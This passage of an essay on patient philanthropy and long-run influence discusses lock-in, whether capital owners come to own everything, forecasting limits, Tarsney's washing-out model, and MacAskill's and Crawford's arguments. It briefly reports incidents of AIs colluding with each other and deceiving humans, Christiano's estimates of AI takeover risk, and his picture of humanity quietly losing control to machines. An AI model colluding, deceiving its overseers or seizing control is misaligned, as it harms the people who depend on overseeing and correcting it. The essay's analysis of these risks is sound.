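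An owner who wants lock-in on their own terms must also be able to give a machine the values they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Developers were still having trouble in 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Ryan Greenblatt discussed recent incidents of AIs colluding and deceiving humans. This difficulty weakens the case that today's owners will keep their influence, but it doesn't make lock-in much less likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned AI could end up ruling the world if people keep building more capable machines without solving the problem.

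### Whether the owners of capital would own everything

The economic half of Christiano's model came up again in December 2025 in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Patel and Philip Trammell, who had defended long-lived charitable funds against Gwern. The essay revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. But they argue that once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital will be useful without extra workers, so returns will stay high and the share of income that goes to capital, historically between 20% and 40%, will rise towards 100%.

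Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become more concentrated than Christiano's model implies. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, because ownership of shares is already extremely unequal. But the rich tend to save more, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to everyone else. Eventually almost everything would belong to those who were richest at the transition and then saved the most, or to their heirs. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality.

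This is mixed news for a small altruistic fund. Patient investing would earn even higher returns than it does now, and charitable trusts that spend slowly would hold a growing share of the world's wealth. But a fund that can't get into the best investments would fall behind those that can. Trammell and Patel say that anyone who starts outside the richest group would need to take unusually large risks, and would probably go bust.

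The economist Brian Albrecht replied in January 2026 with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70%, but thinks reaching 100% takes extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital can do that only if the return on one more machine always exceeds what savers demand for waiting plus what the machine loses in value. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. If savers want 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, the return has to stay above 33% forever.

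Albrecht also thinks the proposed tax would hurt workers. Savers who earn less after tax will save less, so firms will have fewer machines and wages will fall for as long as people still work. International agreement can stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they can still spend it instead of investing it.

Albrecht's objection weakens the forecast that labour's share will vanish more than it weakens Christiano's model. Even if capital's share stopped at 70%, someone with 1% of all capital would receive 0.7% of world product instead of 0.3%, which is a large change. Obsolescence doesn't alter the shares either if it affects every owner equally, as Christiano said of accidents. It matters if the gains from each new generation of machines go to different people, and closed private companies make that more likely. The dispute over tax is a bigger problem for Christiano. Trammell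 and Patel expect a shift to capital to make redistribution easier in a democracy, apart from the difficulty of international coordination, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. A majority that taxed capital heavily enough would stop shares from lasting, whatever the effect on growth. So whether influence lasts depends partly on who controls governments when AI arrives, as well as on who owns the machines.

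### Christiano's later estimates

By 2021, Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center and thought mainly about machines that do not try to do what people want. He told Daniel Filan, on the podcast *AXRP*, that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds, and he thought the loss from complete failure would be close to 100%. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that within 10 years AI would be able to do most human tasks much faster, rising to about 25% within 20 years and about 50% within 40.

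He still pictured failure, by default, as a quiet loss of control. He compared humanity to a person who is very rich on paper and gives orders to subordinates, but finds that nothing ever happens and can't work out whom to hold responsible. The comparison exposes a weakness in the 2014 model, which assumes that whoever owns 1% of the machines also controls what they do.

His estimates had become far more urgent by November 2026, when he spoke to Patel as a private citizen, having recently joined OpenAI's board. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year unless developers slow down. By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly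 above 10% if developers continue at full speed. He thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his position as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

The 2021 and 2026 figures measure different things, but they are roughly comparable if a takeover would destroy most of the future's value. On that assumption, Christiano's 2026 estimate of the risk in a single year is about the same as the low end of his 2021 estimate for the whole transition to AI.

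He also changed his mind about slowing down. In 2014, he thought that avoiding rapid growth would take unprecedented coordination and that regulation was unlikely to prevent such growth. He now wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, they could not safely slow down later, because someone else might steal the technology and carry on. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year also leaves little reason to keep saving for it. A fund that grows 1% a year faster than the world economy would gain only 1% relative to it by waiting a year, and by then AI might already be out of anyone's control.

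## What forecasting, history and formal models show about lasting effects

### The forecasting record

Nearly all the evidence on how well people predict social events covers the next few years or decades. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, presents this evidence as a reason to doubt that anyone can predictably influence the far future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts were often little better than chance, and that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Researchers who compared short-range and long-range forecasts found that the long-range ones were less accurate. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses.

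Tarsney thinks Tetlock may be too pessimistic about his own data, because the experts' accuracy fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it, which is all that predictable influence requires. But Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that they were often imprecise and gave no probabilities, and Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. So we can't tell from this evidence whether accuracy eventually falls to chance or levels off slightly above it.

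Tarsney (2019) points out in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that influence is also harder than forecasting, because you have to know what would have happened otherwise. He suspects that the things most worth changing are often the hardest to predict. He is confident that the local supercluster will still contain more than a million galaxies in a million years, because nobody can change that. Initials carved deep into a rock in an empty field might last as long, because nobody will care enough to remove them. But anything important that people can change will attract others who want to change it too.

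One possible exception, which Tarsney credits to Trammell, is that the founders of family fortunes may be able to predict better than chance how their actions will affect distant heirs. They are in much the same position as the grandmother with the education trust.

### An altruist in 1700

Tobias Baumann, whose priority is reducing suffering, doubts in *How can we influence the long-term future?* (2019) that an altruist in 1700 could have found specific actions to change the outcome of the Industrial Revolution, even if they had known it was coming. He thinks history may eventually reach a steady state in which power and values stop shifting, but puts the chance of this happening within 1,000 years at less than 50%, assuming humanity survives. Until then, he says, the values of those in power will change many times, so he reaches the "frustrating conclusion" that our influence on the far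 future may be limited. He allows that a steady state could be close, that new technology could compress thousands of years of change into a few decades, or that some values might be unusually persistent. Because our actions matter much more in those cases, he thinks it is reasonable to act as if one of them is true, though he admits that this resembles Pascal's wager.

In a 2019 podcast interview, Christiano asked what message people today might want to send back to 1700. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) summarise the episode and say that some message would probably have made history go better. It could have passed on hard-won lessons, social science that helps people keep the peace, and questions that deserved earlier research, while leaving out anything that would speed up weapons development. Christiano asked because he was interested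 in what message humanity could leave for a civilisation that evolves after our extinction. He thought such a message could change how that civilisation's technology developed, but that steering the civilisation towards wiser institutions was more speculative.

The two answers are compatible, because the people writing the message have three centuries of hindsight, while Baumann's altruist knows only the eventual outcome. If Christiano is right, someone who knew enough could have improved history from 1700 onwards, but it doesn't follow that anyone alive then knew enough. People in 1700 could instead have saved money for others who would know more. At the 2% yearly loss and 1% relative growth in the earlier example, the fund's expected share of the world's wealth in 2000 would have been a little under 5% of its starting share.

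Hanson points out in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe* that systems return to equilibrium after most pushes, which helps explain why direct efforts to have a lasting effect so often fail. One way around this is to influence a system while it is still flexible, if it will later become rigid. People who set early standards for AM radio and fax machines had outsized influence, but it shrank as those technologies declined. A world government might last much longer and keep features that its founders gave it.

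Hanson also recommends the kind of long-lived fund discussed earlier. He thinks another upheaval on the scale of the farming or industrial revolution may come in a century or so, and that it might be worth saving for. His advice is much the same as Christiano's, although he accepts most of what sceptics say about effects fading over time.

### Tarsney's model of a lasting difference

Tarsney puts numbers on the worry about washing out by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. A grant for public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. A grant for reducing the risk of human extinction, perhaps through research on new pathogens, might do far more good or almost none. He works out its value in three steps:

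1. The grant raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now by a small amount, p.
2. After that, events that cancel its effect occur at a yearly rate r. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might arise where humanity had died out. The chance that nothing has cancelled the effect after t years is e^(−rt).
3. Meanwhile, the amount at stake grows. If people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time.

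The expected value of the grant is therefore

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here v(t) is how much better it is, per year, to have a civilisation than not, and the integral adds this up over the whole future. If r is 1 in 10,000, the effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The decay always overtakes the growth eventually, but if r is small enough, a lot of value accumulates first.

Tarsney mostly chooses values that are unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total effort, so p is 2 in 10^14. He also assumes that Earth keeps producing about as much welfare as it does now, that each settled star supports 300 million people, and that settlement begins in 1,000 years at a tenth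 of the speed of light. He finds r too uncertain to estimate, so he reports results for a wide range of values. The table shows the value of the survival grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | Humanity settles the stars | Humanity stays in the solar system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
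| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 0.012 |

If humanity settles the stars, the survival grant is better when r is below about 0.0135% a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a yearly risk about 50 times that threshold. Most other estimates that Tarsney cites imply a risk of at least 0.01% a year today, so for the grant to be better, civilisation would probably have to become safer than it is now, or at least no more dangerous.

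If humanity stays in the solar system, r must be below about one in 83 million. This strict limit depends heavily on Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If p were one in ten billion and Earth produced 100 times as much welfare, r could be as high as 0.006.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about r and about space settlement. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance that r is no more than one in a million. The survival grant is then worth at least 47 times the health grant. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that each star powers computers running 10^25 happy minds, and a small chance of faster space travel, the figure rises to 160 billion.

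These results depend on tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. Even in the more modest case, nearly all the value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario in which the grant has a 2-in-10^14 chance of making the difference, for a combined chance of 2 in 10^20. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the scenario with computers might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make its contribution negligible. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits that his own bounds are partly subjective. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds up for people who simply maximise expected value, but that others can reasonably worry about relying on such odds. The odds are much less extreme if $1 million can buy a one-in-ten-million reduction in risk and a large, stable future in space is likely.

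The model concerns survival, so it doesn't directly test Christiano's argument. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of values and institutions, since later people can undo them or might have made them anyway. A fund that faces a 2% yearly loss does worse still, with an r about 150 times his threshold. But a fund only has to last until an opportunity arises, when its holders can spend it on something with a much lower r.

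### Whether anyone can tell good effects from bad

Tarsney also assumes that p is positive and gives it a precise value. The cluelessness objection is that we may not even be able to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Suppose the evidence allows any value of p from -1 in 10^14 to +2 in 10^14. With r at 1 in 100,000, the survival grant could then be worth anywhere from -17,000 to +33,000 health grants. A larger future widens this range at both ends, so it doesn't help us decide whether to make the grant.

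Building capacity might avoid the problem. In his 2019 talk, Tarsney lists saving for future altruists among "robustly positive strategies", which could help in many possible futures, including ones nobody has yet imagined. But he adds that savers still have to predict confiscation and value drift, and enough drift would make the expected effect negative.

So building capacity replaces the question of direction with an easier one. Instead of tracing an action's effects over millions of years, savers have to judge whether their successors will broadly share their aims, and the history of foundations, churches and political movements offers some evidence about that. The successors must also understand long-run effects better than we do. If everyone will always be clueless about these effects, no opportunity for predictable influence will ever arise, and the first premise of Christiano's argument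 is false.

Christiano's thinking about AI moved in a similar direction. He told Wiblin in 2019 that he had once believed an AI system would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had since come to think that a system that respected people's short-term preferences well enough would leave them able to correct mistakes later. This too relies on later people using that ability well.

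### MacAskill's reply to washing out

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that lasting effects other than extinction are fairly likely this century. He sets three conditions that an effect has to meet:

- it could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently;
- it will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime;
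- it predictably changes the expected value of civilisation, even in the very distant future.

MacAskill accepts that human societies have changed constantly so far, but he compares them to a roulette ball, which keeps moving only until it settles in a slot. He argues that advanced technology could end the change, partly through the AI-run institutions described earlier and partly because there would eventually be little left to invent. He also points to space settlement. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first may be able to keep them indefinitely.

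A short period of control could also lead to a much longer one. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that even the American founders may turn out to have influenced the far future in a way they would have liked, if the United States leads in AI and builds institutions on their liberal ideals. The founders tried to make those ideals last, though they could not have foreseen AI.

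Some people accept that most effects wash out but make an exception for extinction. MacAskill replies that extinction may be less final than they think. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation too, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad for the far future is already comparing the value of different civilisations. He sees no strong reason why they could not also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

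MacAskill argues much more convincingly about how effects could last than about how we could know which ones to want. But an approaching lock-in makes the forecasting problem smaller, because people need to forecast only up to that point. If Christiano's 2026 estimates are roughly right, it could be only years away, and Tetlock's experts still did better than chance over such periods. Baumann was pessimistic in 2019 partly because he doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon, and that doubt is much harder to defend now. However, such rapid change could be unusually hard to forecast.

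### Whether more capacity makes the future better

Even if capacity survives, it improves the future only if its holders do more good with it than other people would. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) describes two stories people tell about a good future. In one, people want good lives for themselves and bargain with each other, which leads to a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their share of influence to make the world better. Christiano thought altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

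For that to be true, resources would have to do at least 99 times as much good in altruists' hands as in other people's. At exactly 99 times, raising the altruists' share from 1% to 2% would make the future about half as good again. This seems a strong reason to build altruists' capacity, but Christiano expected their influence to grow anyway. He argued that selection favours patience in politics as well as in investing, because people who care about the next century use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today's disputes. He was also fairly optimistic about other people's aims. By his standards, a future that followed humanity's combined long-term interests might be 10 times worse than one that followed his values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He was therefore more concerned with avoiding disruption than with increasing altruists' influence.

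Four months later, in *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argued against trying to change society's long-term values. He thought success was far-fetched, but he objected mainly to the goal itself. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann takes the central point to be that spreading values is often a zero-sum game, in which groups cancel out each other's efforts. Baumann replies that altruists' values are almost never exact opposites, and that good arguments help everyone reflect. New altruists could also help shape important events in the coming decades, even if the overall balance of values later reverted.

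The objection also applies to saving, because a fund's share of the world's wealth can grow only if someone else's shrinks. It applies less to better forecasting or better group decisions, which can help people with many different aims.

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, attacks Christiano's optimism about patience. He divides people into altruists who care about the long term and share Christiano's values, people who care mainly about the short term, and fanatics who care about the long term but want something terrible. Each group's share of the population, x, changes according to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

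dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here f is the rate at which the group spreads its values and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population. If there are no fanatics and altruists always spread faster than short-term thinkers, altruists eventually make up almost the whole population. Crawford then starts with 1% altruists (rate 1.5), 0.2% fanatics (rate 1.8) and 98.8% short-term thinkers (rate 1). The altruists' share peaks at just over 20%, when fanatics are already about half the population, and then falls while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

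Crawford made up these rates for illustration, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. He also leaves out lock-in, which could stop the process while either altruists or fanatics are ahead. But his basic objection doesn't depend on the numbers. If patience brings influence, it does so for anyone who cares about the future, whatever their goals.

He adds that altruists may be slower to use the influence they have. They know their plans could go badly wrong and that they might later reject their present values, so they have good reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible. Fanatics have fewer such doubts, and people with purely short-term aims can reshape institutions without caring what happens afterwards. Someone less careful could therefore take an opportunity while altruists are still considering it.
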